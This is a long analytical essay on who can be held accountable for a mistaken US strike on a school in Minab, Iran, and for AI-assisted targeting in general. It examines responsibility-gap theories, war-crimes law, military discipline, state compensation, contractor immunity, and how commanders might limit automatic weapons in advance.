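A separate group of specialists might have questioned the target. The Biden administration had expanded the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. These teams map where civilians live and work, estimate who might be present at a target and suggest less dangerous ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told the Los Angeles Times that he had cut several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in total, and that the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one.

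No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this both to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. The second reason matters because even a fully staffed team cannot find a mistake in a list it never sees. Such reviews were not required, but they had become routine in recent years.

The cuts alone would have made a full review very difficult. At ten minutes per target, ten specialists could have reviewed the first day's list in about 17 hours, while one person would have needed a week, working around the clock. A lone specialist could have reviewed only the strikes that seemed most likely to endanger civilians, but a selection based on the main database might have left out the school, which was listed there as a military facility.

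Nobody knows whether a review would have prevented the strike. A specialist who looked at recent images would probably have noticed the playground, but one who started from the official classification might have repeated the error. The missing review is still relevant to accountability because the cuts and the decision to leave the team out were deliberate, and whoever made them had much more time to think than the people who finalized the target list.

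Some members of Congress have tried to hold Hegseth responsible for this. In September 2026, Rep. Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach him, and one of its articles linked the strike to the weakening of civilian protections. The resolution, as quoted by DeCamp, also alleges that Hegseth removed the senior military lawyers responsible for independent legal oversight. The resolution is an accusation and does not establish that the cuts caused the strike.

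### The dispute over the Pentagon's report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to the officials. An early internal review in March found that the United States was probably responsible. A fuller investigation began the same month, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence.

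The government's public statements have been inconsistent. President Donald Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports that Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, connected the damage to a US attack when he testified to the House of Representatives in May. On July 14, Trump told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to explain the incident. The official position was that the matter remained under investigation and that the United States does not target civilians.

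In September, without waiting for the Pentagon, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States and to conclude that it was a war crime. The mission wrote that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence", which matters because carelessness alone is usually not enough for a war crime. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and the mission cannot punish anyone. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

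Members of Congress had been asking for the Pentagon's own findings since at least July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On October 8, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth to explain civilian casualties in Iran, according to 24sata's *Pentagon nakon izbora sprema izviješće o napadu na školu u Iranu*. A week later, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the November 3 congressional elections, but that the exact timing was not settled. In late November, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not released its conclusions.

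Congress could force the Pentagon to disclose more through the annual defense bill. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete. Months ago, officials described the investigation as nearly finished, yet in October the Pentagon insisted that it was still going on. A report to a committee also need not become public. The Senate's draft included language intended to force the release of this report and others on civilian harm.

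It is not yet known which wording will survive. On December 3, 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that negotiations were continuing and that the text might come out that weekend (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Even if the final bill omits the requirement, the report could still become public. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress and have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon (The Legal 500, 2026, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*). Committee chairs can demand documents and call witnesses without a new law.

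### One decision-maker or many

Many people contributed to both mistakes. The Gettysburg's captain relied on faulty software, an incomplete plan and a crew that had barely worked with the rest of the strike group. But investigators knew to question him first, because navy regulations make a commanding officer responsible for the whole ship and he had decided to fire. They could then work back to the training and the equipment.

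The public account of the Minab strike starts with a database entry. It describes analysts, planners, a software company and a reduced civilian-harm team, each responsible for a small part of the error. Officials attributed the strike to an accumulation of smaller decisions. But lawyers and operational commanders normally review a target before anyone launches a missile, so someone with authority presumably approved this one. That person may be unnamed because of secrecy, rather than because no one was responsible. If the full report names an officer who approved the school as a target without looking at a recent image, the case will more closely resemble that of the Gettysburg.

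The Navy took 347 days to publish its findings on the Gettysburg, and only 279 days had passed since the school strike by December 4, 2026, so the delay alone does not prove that the Pentagon is hiding something. But the military acted differently in the meantime. Central Command acknowledged the shootdown on the day it happened and described it as apparent friendly fire.

The Gettysburg's targets were American aviators, who gave evidence to investigators and whose complaints became part of the official record. Relatives of the Minab victims are instead seeking compensation from the United States through a civil case in Tehran, where a court held the first hearing in late November. An Iranian vice president said the government was also pursuing legal action in the United States and four European countries. An Iranian court may award damages, but it has little practical means of making American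 officers testify or produce Maven's records.

The severity of the harm therefore does not explain who has had to answer for it so far. Nobody died in the shootdown, yet the Navy published a judgment on the captain's decision. Zarei, whose son Ali died in the Minab strike, told the news agency EFE that he wanted to know how and why a country with the best missiles, radars and satellites had attacked the school. Cooper, whose command carried out the strike, also ordered the investigation that could establish this.

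## Who can be held legally responsible when no one person saw or decided enough?

A criminal court can convict people for a mistaken strike only if their own conduct and state of mind meet a legal test. If each contributor saw only a small part of the situation, perhaps none of them will meet it, even if an inquiry can name them all. A responsibility gap is a case in which a machine's action causes harm and no person meets the conditions for being responsible. Scholars disagree about how common such gaps are, partly because some have war-crimes trials in mind, while others would count a reprimand or a payment to the victims' families as a form of accountability.

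### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its best-known form, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody is in that position. The manual tells operators what the machine will do, so they answer for normal use, and the manufacturer answers for defects.
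3. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to bear responsibility justly.

Matthias imagined an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings. Matthias argued that a human supervisor does not solve the problem if the machine has better information than the supervisor or works too fast to follow. Both can be true of targeting software that never learns, so this part of his argument applies to many systems besides those that learn.

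The weakest step in the argument is the one from unpredictability to a lack of responsibility. People who cannot predict a particular error may still know how often errors happen. If tests show that software misclassifies one building in 100, a commander who runs 1,000 buildings through it should expect about ten mistakes. The commander can't tell which ten buildings will be wrong, but can decide whether that number is acceptable and what checks would find the mistakes. Matthias rejected statistics as an answer because they do not guarantee that a given machine will work. But courts regularly punish people for risks they chose to take, including drivers who speed past a school without knowing which child might run into the road.

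Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, started from the just war principle that someone must be able to take responsibility for each death, because armies owe that much respect even to their enemies. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and ruled out each possible culprit. The programmers are not responsible if they warned buyers that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if it acts on experience they never gave it. The commanding officer is not responsible if the machine chose the target itself. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. He compared them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too young to bear the blame.

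Sparrow did not think existing weapons had reached this point. He granted that a merely unpredictable weapon resembles long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot accepts the risk that it will land in the wrong place. But he saw a version of the problem in fighter jets whose software interprets data from several sensors and marks each contact as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision but depends on the software's identification.

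### Replies from military practice

Armed forces already divide responsibility between the person who kills and the person in command. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* illustrates this with Steven Green, an American soldier who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old Iraqi girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, yet the Army kept him on duty. His guilt does not reduce his superiors' blame for leaving an obviously unfit soldier in a combat role. Schieman regards an autonomous weapon as a sophisticated tool and so places all the blame for a wrongful killing on the people who decided what to trust it with.

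This comparison works well for a weapon that has already failed to tell civilians from fighters, but less well for one that passed every test and then failed without warning, because that weapon's commander had nothing like Green's statements to act on.

James Kraska, a law professor at the US Naval War College, denies that there is any accountability gap. He argues that commanders are directly accountable for every weapon and method they use, including AI, and that superiors, civilian leaders and military courts can all impose consequences on them. Filler makes a similar argument in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, based on the US Navy's rule that a captain is responsible for a collision even if asleep at the time. Filler argues that any gap comes from an institution's deliberate or negligent choices, because a commander may not lawfully use a system without a reliable understanding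 of how it will behave.

Kraska and Filler show that a superior can always demand an explanation from a commander, which is most of what Bovens meant by accountability. Their argument does not establish the commander's guilt, because a court needs proof of personal fault to imprison a captain for a subordinate's mistake. Sparrow worried about punishing officers for events outside their control, and a rule that the commander must always answer for what happens makes such punishment more likely.

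### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Responsibility was hard to divide long before armed forces used AI. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands," in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson preferred to judge each official's own contribution, and he did not accept ignorance as an excuse if the official should have known better. He rejected simply blaming the person at the top, who may have known little, or the organization as a whole, because that excuses its members.

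In targeting, every participant may have a plausible excuse. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how this happens. The analyst may feel that the commander forced an unrealistic casualty estimate. The commander relies on that estimate and approves a strike that appears to be within the limits. Both can then blame poor intelligence.

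An inquiry may also blame one person too much. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because blaming the operator protects the technology and the organization behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Her research on aviation, which Bo cites, found that automated systems took over more of the flying while responsibility stayed with the pilot. An armed force can make both mistakes if it punishes the operator and then stops investigating everyone else.

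### An approval in 20 seconds

An invented case helps compare the legal tests. An officer must approve a building as a target, reject it or defer it to a slower review. Software has combined three sources. Live drone video shows men unloading crates, and a suspected fighter's phone is active on the same street. A database lists the building as a weapons store, but the entry is 14 months old and a clinic has since moved in. The screen shows a 91 percent chance that the building is a valid target, but not the dates of the information. Opening the database entry takes 40 seconds, but the colonel in charge has told reviewers to spend no more than 20 seconds on each target. The officer approves, and the strike kills 12 people in the clinic.

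The software calculated the 91 percent figure with the method used earlier for radar reports. If one in ten such buildings is a valid target, the starting odds are 1 to 9. The video is twice as likely if the building is a valid target, the phone signal three times as likely, and a current database entry 15 times as likely. Multiplying the odds by all three gives 10 to 1, or 91 percent. But an entry too old to mean anything should leave the odds unchanged, and the video and phone signal alone give only 40 percent. The officer thinks the building is almost certainly a weapons store, while someone who knew the entry's age would think it probably was not.

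### Criminal liability and the mental element

Scharf and Bazzy (2026) explain in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that a war-crimes conviction normally requires proof of purpose or knowledge. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets out this requirement, and Article 32 makes a mistake of fact a defense if it means that the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. To convict the officer of intentionally attacking civilians, prosecutors would have to prove that the officer knew the people in the building were civilians and meant to attack them. An officer who sincerely believed that the building was a weapons store did not commit that crime, however careless the approval was.

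Recklessness requires less than intent. A reckless person recognizes a serious risk and takes it without justification. International courts have disagreed about whether this is enough for an unlawful attack on civilians. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, but judges at the International Criminal Court required direct intent in a 2008 decision that Bo cites. Bo expects cases involving AI to move toward tests based on knowledge and risk, because people will increasingly supervise attacks instead of carrying them out.

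Even if recklessness were enough, prosecutors would have to prove what the officer was aware of. If the screen had shown the 14-month-old date, an approval could have been reckless. Without the date, the officer can say that nothing on the screen suggested a risk and there was no time to look further. An officer who had found outdated entries behind several earlier targets and then stopped checking would have a much weaker defense. The time limit also makes proof harder, since a decision made in 20 seconds usually leaves investigators no notes or discussion to examine.

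Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes the same difficulty for fully autonomous weapons. A programmer or commander may have helped cause an unlawful attack, but that alone does not prove intent, knowledge or recklessness if the machine misread its sensors.

A court can sometimes establish what people knew even when they relied on AI. In late 2023, Israel used an experimental audio tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. According to press reports cited by Scharf and Bazzy, officers approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and more than 125 civilians died. Scharf and Bazzy consider this an example of AI complicating accountability. But if the warnings reached the officers who approved the strike, a court could ask whether they expected civilian deaths that were clearly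 excessive in relation to the military advantage. It would not need to know how the audio tool worked to answer that question, just as it would not if a human informant had located Biari.

### Command responsibility

Command responsibility appears to offer a way to reach the colonel. Modern versions of the doctrine go back to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. Under Article 28, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, prosecutors of a military commander must show that:

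- forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, and the crime resulted from a failure to control the forces properly.

The test is stricter for civilian superiors. According to CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, prosecutors must prove that the superior knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A civilian official who never asked how old the database was would probably not fit that description.

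The colonel set the time limit, had far more time to think than the officer did, and should have known that reviewers could not open the database entry. But Article 28 makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes, and the officer's mistake was not a crime, so the doctrine fails at its first requirement. Knowing that reviews were poor is also different from knowing that subordinates were about to commit war crimes.

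Scharf and Bazzy would fill this gap by treating software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to ensure that it was properly designed and tested, monitor it, and stop it when necessary. Any punishment would go to the people responsible. The proposal would also cover developers and procurement officers. A second proposal, based on "digital co-perpetrators", would extend legal responsibility to people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely.

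Judges probably could not adopt the first proposal under the present treaty. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI has no intent, so software cannot commit the crime that Article 28 requires. Under Article 22, judges must also interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and must not extend them by analogy. Most developers would also fail the effective control test because they cannot give orders to the people using their software. A legislature could avoid these problems by creating a new offense of deploying a targeting system without reasonable checks.

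Scharf and Bazzy also worry that a commander cannot easily know what an opaque system will do. That matters less in the invented case, because the colonel could have noticed that the screen showed no dates without understanding the software's calculations, and one practice run with an outdated entry would have exposed the problem.

The Rome Statute is also limited in practice because neither the United States nor Israel has joined it. The International Criminal Court can still try their personnel in some situations, such as when a crime is committed on a member state's territory, but prosecution usually depends on the two countries' own courts.

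### Discipline

Military law can punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime. Under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, dereliction of duty requires proof that a person had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it willfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. Commanders can also reprimand subordinates or remove them from their posts without a trial.

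The colonel faces more legal risk than the officer under this test. Prosecutors at a court-martial would need to identify a duty, such as an order requiring commanders to have targets verified, and show that the 20-second limit made that duty impossible to carry out. The officer can argue that the colonel ordered the pace. That argument is weaker if reviewers could defer doubtful targets, but an officer who saw "91 percent" had no obvious reason for doubt.

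Discipline and criminal law can lead to different results, as they did after the 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. US Central Command found that some personnel had violated the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but said the violations were not war crimes because nobody had intentionally attacked a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, none of whom faced criminal charges.

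*Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dickinson, 2018) calls the importance of administrative accountability "overlooked" in the debate about such weapons. Administrative accountability deserves more attention because an armed force can use it without proving intent and can apply it to planners and equipment buyers as well as operators. But the officers who impose discipline work for the organization that made the mistake, and they often keep the results secret, as the US Navy did with the punishments after the Gettysburg shootdown.

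### The state's responsibility and feasible precautions

A state is responsible under international law when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is simple in the invented case because the officer, the colonel and the database staff all act for the same state, so a claimant does not have to identify which of them was most at fault.

The claimant must still prove a breach. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Many states define "feasible" as what is practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. A court should therefore judge the attack on the information reasonably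 available then, not on what investigators learned later.

A 40-second check was not feasible for the officer within the 20-second limit, but the state chose that limit. If the building would still be there later and no attack was under way, the state's forces could have spent another minute checking it or sent it to the slower review. Before the campaign began, they could also have arranged to display the date of the entry. A ship's crew facing a missile 20 seconds away does not have that extra time, so the same short review could satisfy the rule in air defense and violate it in a planned bombing.

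Victims' families may find the breach hard to prove because they would need to know that the entry was old and that someone could have checked it, and both facts are in military files. Lawyers also disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the rules that protect civilians. If it does not, a state whose staff took every feasible precaution owes no reparation for the civilians it killed by mistake.

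### Compensation and "war torts"

Families who can prove a breach may still have no court that will hear their claim. In 2012, the International Court of Justice ruled that a state is immune in another country's courts for harm that its armed forces cause there during an armed conflict. That immunity is an obstacle to the Minab families' lawsuit in Tehran. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims against the government but excludes those arising from combat during wartime.

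Governments sometimes compensate victims even when no one is held legally responsible. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the Vincennes shootdown, and the two countries settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranian victims without admitting legal liability, and no court judged the captain's decision or the US Navy's procedures.

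The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof wants to require states to make such payments for civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war. In *War Torts* (2022) she argued that the law of armed conflict has a "built-in accountability gap", because nobody is liable for lawful acts that harm civilians by accident. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation, and a "war tort" would be the equivalent for civilians harmed in war. The families in the invented case would have to show that the strike killed civilians, but not what the officer knew or what precautions were feasible.

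A system of state payments would help families most when the evidence is secret or nobody was at fault. It would also give the government a financial reason to replace outdated entries. But a state could come to treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war, and families could be paid without learning who made the decision or why. States would have to agree to the system, and those that bomb most often would have the strongest reason to refuse.

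### Contractors and their immunities

The families might instead sue the company that designed a screen without dates. In American law, the main obstacle is the government contractor defense, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter whose escape hatch opened outward, allegedly trapping a pilot underwater. The defense protects a company from a claim over a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

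If the military approved the screen's layout and the company delivered it, the first two conditions are probably met. The third depends on what the company knew. The company could lose the defense if its support staff heard officers say that the software removed old entries automatically, realized that this was false and told nobody. If the officers never mentioned their belief, the company would probably keep the defense.

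A federal appeals court went further in *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a lawsuit by relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655. It dismissed their claims against both the government and companies involved in building the Aegis system, because the law on combat activities also prevented claims against the contractors. Other courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends. The protection lets a military buy weapons without involving their makers in every dispute about combat, but it can also prevent a court from examining a design fault.

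### Judging people and machines together

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that the gap in legal responsibility created by autonomous weapons is special. A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle, sincerely believing it is an enemy tank, commits no crime. Heller argues that a gap is a reason for concern only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers, and he expects machines to identify targets more accurately than soldiers do.

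Bo replies that armed forces mostly combine people and machines, so counting each side's mistakes separately makes little sense. There are also no good statistics on how often human soldiers choose the wrong target. She uses the idea of a "forced error", a human mistake that earlier conditions in the system made inevitable. If reviewers could not realistically defer a target, the officer's approval was close to a forced error.

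Bo's approach changes what investigators would find in the invented case. If they examined only the officer, they would record a failure to check the database, while testing only the software might lead them to conclude that it combined the feeds as its designers intended. By examining both, they would discover that the missing dates and the 20-second limit made outdated entries almost impossible to catch. They could then ask who approved the screen, who set the limit and whether either knew about the other's decision.

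Criminal law would have to change to take full account of this. Bo expects more cases about failures to supervise, and more attention to whether developers and users could have foreseen the harm. She also notes that it may be impossible to prove causation if nobody can reconstruct how the software reached its output. But she does not propose a complete legal test, and adding up small faults raises a fairness problem. If a database clerk, a designer and a colonel were each slightly careless, their combined carelessness does not make any of them a war criminal. State responsibility fits her approach better, because if all three work for the state, their conduct already counts as the state's own. If the designer worked for a private company, the state could still be responsible for approving the screen.

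### True gaps, missing evidence and missing political will

War crimes law has a true gap if nobody would meet the test for a war crime even if investigators had complete records and an independent prosecutor were willing to act. The table applies this standard to different versions of the clinic strike.

| What complete records would show | Liability for a war crime | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
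| The officer knew about the clinic | The officer, and the colonel if all the conditions of Article 28 apply | Discipline; state responsibility |
| The officer saw the old date and ignored an obvious risk | The officer, if the court accepts recklessness | Discipline; state responsibility |
| Only the colonel knew that the screen hid old dates | Uncertain; possibly the colonel, if the court accepts recklessness | Discipline for the colonel; state responsibility |
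| Nobody knew, and competent checks would not have exposed the error | Nobody | Compensation only if the state pays without proof of fault |

The last version is a true gap in responsibility for fault, and Crootof's proposal would compensate the families but leave the gap open. This version of the clinic strike is not very likely, because someone could have checked the entry's age. It would be more plausible if the error came from a rare software bug that careful testing had missed.

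If the only surviving record is a click after 20 seconds, investigators cannot tell whether the officer deliberately attacked a clinic or made an unavoidable mistake, and the families would get no explanation in either case. Creating a new crime would not supply the missing evidence, but better records might show that someone met the existing legal test.

In other cases, the evidence exists but nobody with the power to act uses it. Bo writes that no one had yet prosecuted a war crime involving autonomous weapons or AI-enabled targeting systems. This is weak evidence of a gap in the law, because prosecutions for unlawful attacks with conventional weapons are also rare. She attributes that rarity partly to a lack of political will and to a belief that some mistakes are inevitable. A UN mission concluded that the US failure at Minab went beyond negligence, but it was still up to governments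 and courts to decide whether to prosecute individuals.

Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. A complete record could show that the colonel knew about the missing dates, but if the colonel's own superiors decide whether to open a case, they can still choose not to.

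## What can armed forces change before and during an operation?

In the invented clinic strike, the colonel could have prevented the mistake weeks earlier by having the screen show the age of the database entry and giving reviewers more than 20 seconds. Many proposed remedies likewise have someone make the important judgment while there is still time to think. Others preserve a few seconds or minutes for judgment during the operation, or settle who commands a machine with nobody aboard. No single remedy restores all four assumptions behind naval accountability: that someone observed the situation, had time to judge it, could stop the action, and left enough evidence for investigators.

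### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons that a supervisor can override, such as a ship's air defenses in automatic mode. Targeting software such as Maven appears to fall outside the definition because a person approves each target.

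The directive requires designers to leave people room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. ARI objects that the directive never specifies what qualifies as judgment, so an operator who merely scanned a recommendation could satisfy it. According to The Blaze's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion column, the design must also confine each engagement to a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions. This requirement is easier to check because an inquiry can compare the time and place of a shot with the order, without having to decide how much thought anyone gave it.

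Senior Pentagon officials normally review an autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces receive it. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's policy exempts supervised systems from this review if they protect a crewed ship or base from sudden attacks and do not target people. The captain's orders are therefore an especially important check on a ship's automatic defenses.

The directive may already have changed. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. That deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a revision. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions, because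 people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an English version of the Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter in which the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Such systems would move people from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true if the official meant current practice and the chapter is about the future, but the word "critical" also leaves room for automating decisions that the Pentagon considers less important.

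### Deciding in advance

Air-defense crews already work under limits that a commander sets beforehand. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defense or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" lets them fire at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. The Blaze column argues that the same three settings could govern autonomous weapons. A commander might choose weapons free or tight against warships in the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict, and weapons hold in central Tehran, where fighters and civilians use the same streets.

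The setting also determines who is in danger when identification fails. An unidentified missile may get through under weapons tight, while a friendly jet with a broken IFF transponder becomes a permitted target under weapons free. A commander who chooses weapons free therefore needs to know how well the ship's IFF works, and the Gettysburg's watch team did not know that theirs was failing. The column's example also depends on the Taiwan Strait having little civilian traffic, but Iran Air was still flying scheduled passengers across the Persian Gulf in 1988, when it was a combat zone.

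*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a more detailed order called an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. Devitt argues that training can speed up simple reactions but not careful deliberation, so commanders should deliberate before the operation. They would work with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators, and run the system through many scenarios. In simulations, the team would slow down a cyberattack so that people could follow each step, and speed up a months-long undersea patrol so that they stayed alert.

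The resulting document would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it works, the missions it may carry out, the commander's attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and what the machine must record. The commander who signs it would need to know the system in detail. More senior commanders could rely on a summary, but Devitt suggests that they should accept ultimate responsibility for the system's use. Devitt's method leaves each country to set the actual limits.

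The medical comparison is weaker in two respects. A patient's directive mainly affects the patient, who has consented to it, while a military directive may lead to the deaths of people who have not consented. A doctor can interpret a patient's wishes at the bedside, but nobody may have time to interpret an order to an automatic weapon.

### A directive for one ship

The ship in the earlier radar example had about one second to judge a missile flying at 1,000 meters per second. A directive for its automatic defenses might look like this, with all figures invented.

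| Subject | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Targets | Tracks moving faster than 600 m/s that will pass within 1 km of the ship |
| Area | Within 25 km of the ship, outside the corridor for returning aircraft |
| Equipment | The crew has tested the radar and IFF within the past hour |
| Number of shots | Four interceptors, after which a person must approve any more |
| Duration | 02:00 to 06:00, ending early if the data link fails |
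| Approver | The commanding officer, by name |
| Changes | The tactical action officer may cancel the directive but not widen or extend it |
| All other contacts | A person must approve each launch |

The most important choice is the minimum speed for automatic fire. Under the earlier assumptions about tracking and interception, a minimum of 600 meters per second restricts automatic fire to missiles that leave the crew about 14 seconds or less to judge them. An F/A-18 cannot fly that fast, so if the ship had measured speed correctly, the limit would have prevented automatic fire on the two jets near the Gettysburg, whether or not IFF identified them.

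The directive covers a single four-hour watch because people forget settings, as the director who readied the Patriot launchers in 2003 may have done. When it expires, the next team must ask the captain for a new one, and so learns which mode the ship is in.

The captain now has hours instead of a second to make the judgment, and the signed order records it for investigators. They can ask why the captain chose 600 meters per second and who advised it. But the captain has judged a category of contacts, not the particular contact that the ship later fires at. The directive does not restore the assumption that someone observed the situation, and nobody can realistically stop the launch in the last second.

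### Events the author did not foresee

Suppose radar interference creates a false track moving at 1,000 meters per second, much as it did for the Patriot batteries in 2003. The track meets every condition, so the ship fires at a missile that does not exist. The interceptor then homes in on a real aircraft. The directive described the target carefully but did not cover where the interceptor would go if there was no target. The captain could forbid automatic fire whenever a friendly aircraft is near the interceptor's path, but the crew would need the data link to know where those aircraft are.

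The software could also confuse two jets. If it assigns one jet's position to the track of another 2 km behind it, and the two measurements are three seconds apart, the track appears to move forward at about 670 meters per second. The ship could then fire at an ordinary jet because its apparent speed is above the limit. A better directive would require the high speed to last for the full ten seconds that the example already allows for tracking, so it would take no extra time.

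The third event is a failure of the data link, which the author did foresee but may have handled badly. Link 16 was down for about three hours on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown. Under this directive, the ship would have lost its automatic protection throughout, and a fast missile could have hit it before anyone approved a launch. If the directive had stayed in force during the outage, the ship would have kept its protection but known less about friendly aircraft. Omitting the question from the directive would not avoid the choice, because the weapon will either keep firing automatically or stop when the link fails.

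An inquiry should therefore treat the default as one of the captain's decisions. Failing to consider a link failure is harder to defend than considering it and choosing badly, because such failures are well known and the captain has no choice to explain. Only an event that a competent team could not have anticipated would leave a true responsibility gap.

Simulation would uncover some of these problems, but only those its designers included. The simulation in the DASH experiments did not even include weather. Devitt also acknowledges that detailed plans can fail, citing the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a rigid plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

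### Meaningful human command

Diplomats and researchers often ask for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Definitions vary, but they usually require reliable testing, a system of accountability, and trained operators who have clear information and the time and means to intervene. Devitt proposed the alternative of "meaningful human command", in which a commander is responsible for how a machine is used without constantly controlling it.

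In the chapter *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) base the idea on mission command, an approach that goes back to the Prussian army. Leaders explain a mission's purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. They argue that continuous human control fails when an enemy jams communications, and that it gives up the speed that armed forces buy autonomous machines for. They accept that mission command does not transfer completely to machines, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the two cannot have mutual trust.

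In one fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle takes a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a route with some cover and tells the vehicle to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. The vehicle first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 or 3 percent. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

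Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's detour as disciplined initiative, and a human driver would probably have done the same. The order did not cover a loss of communications, so the vehicle filled that gap. But the commander could not stop the first part of the detour, and approving it afterward does not show that anyone judged it beforehand. The approval was also easy to give because the soldier's condition was stable.

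The same freedom would be dangerous in a weapon. If a drone is authorized to search an area of 10 square kilometers and attacks a better target just outside it, nobody has authorized that attack. A directive should therefore separate preferences, which a machine may trade against one another, from boundaries, which it may never cross. Journey time can be a preference, but the types of target, the area and the expiry time of a weapon's authority should be boundaries, even though the weapon will sometimes miss a valid target as a result.

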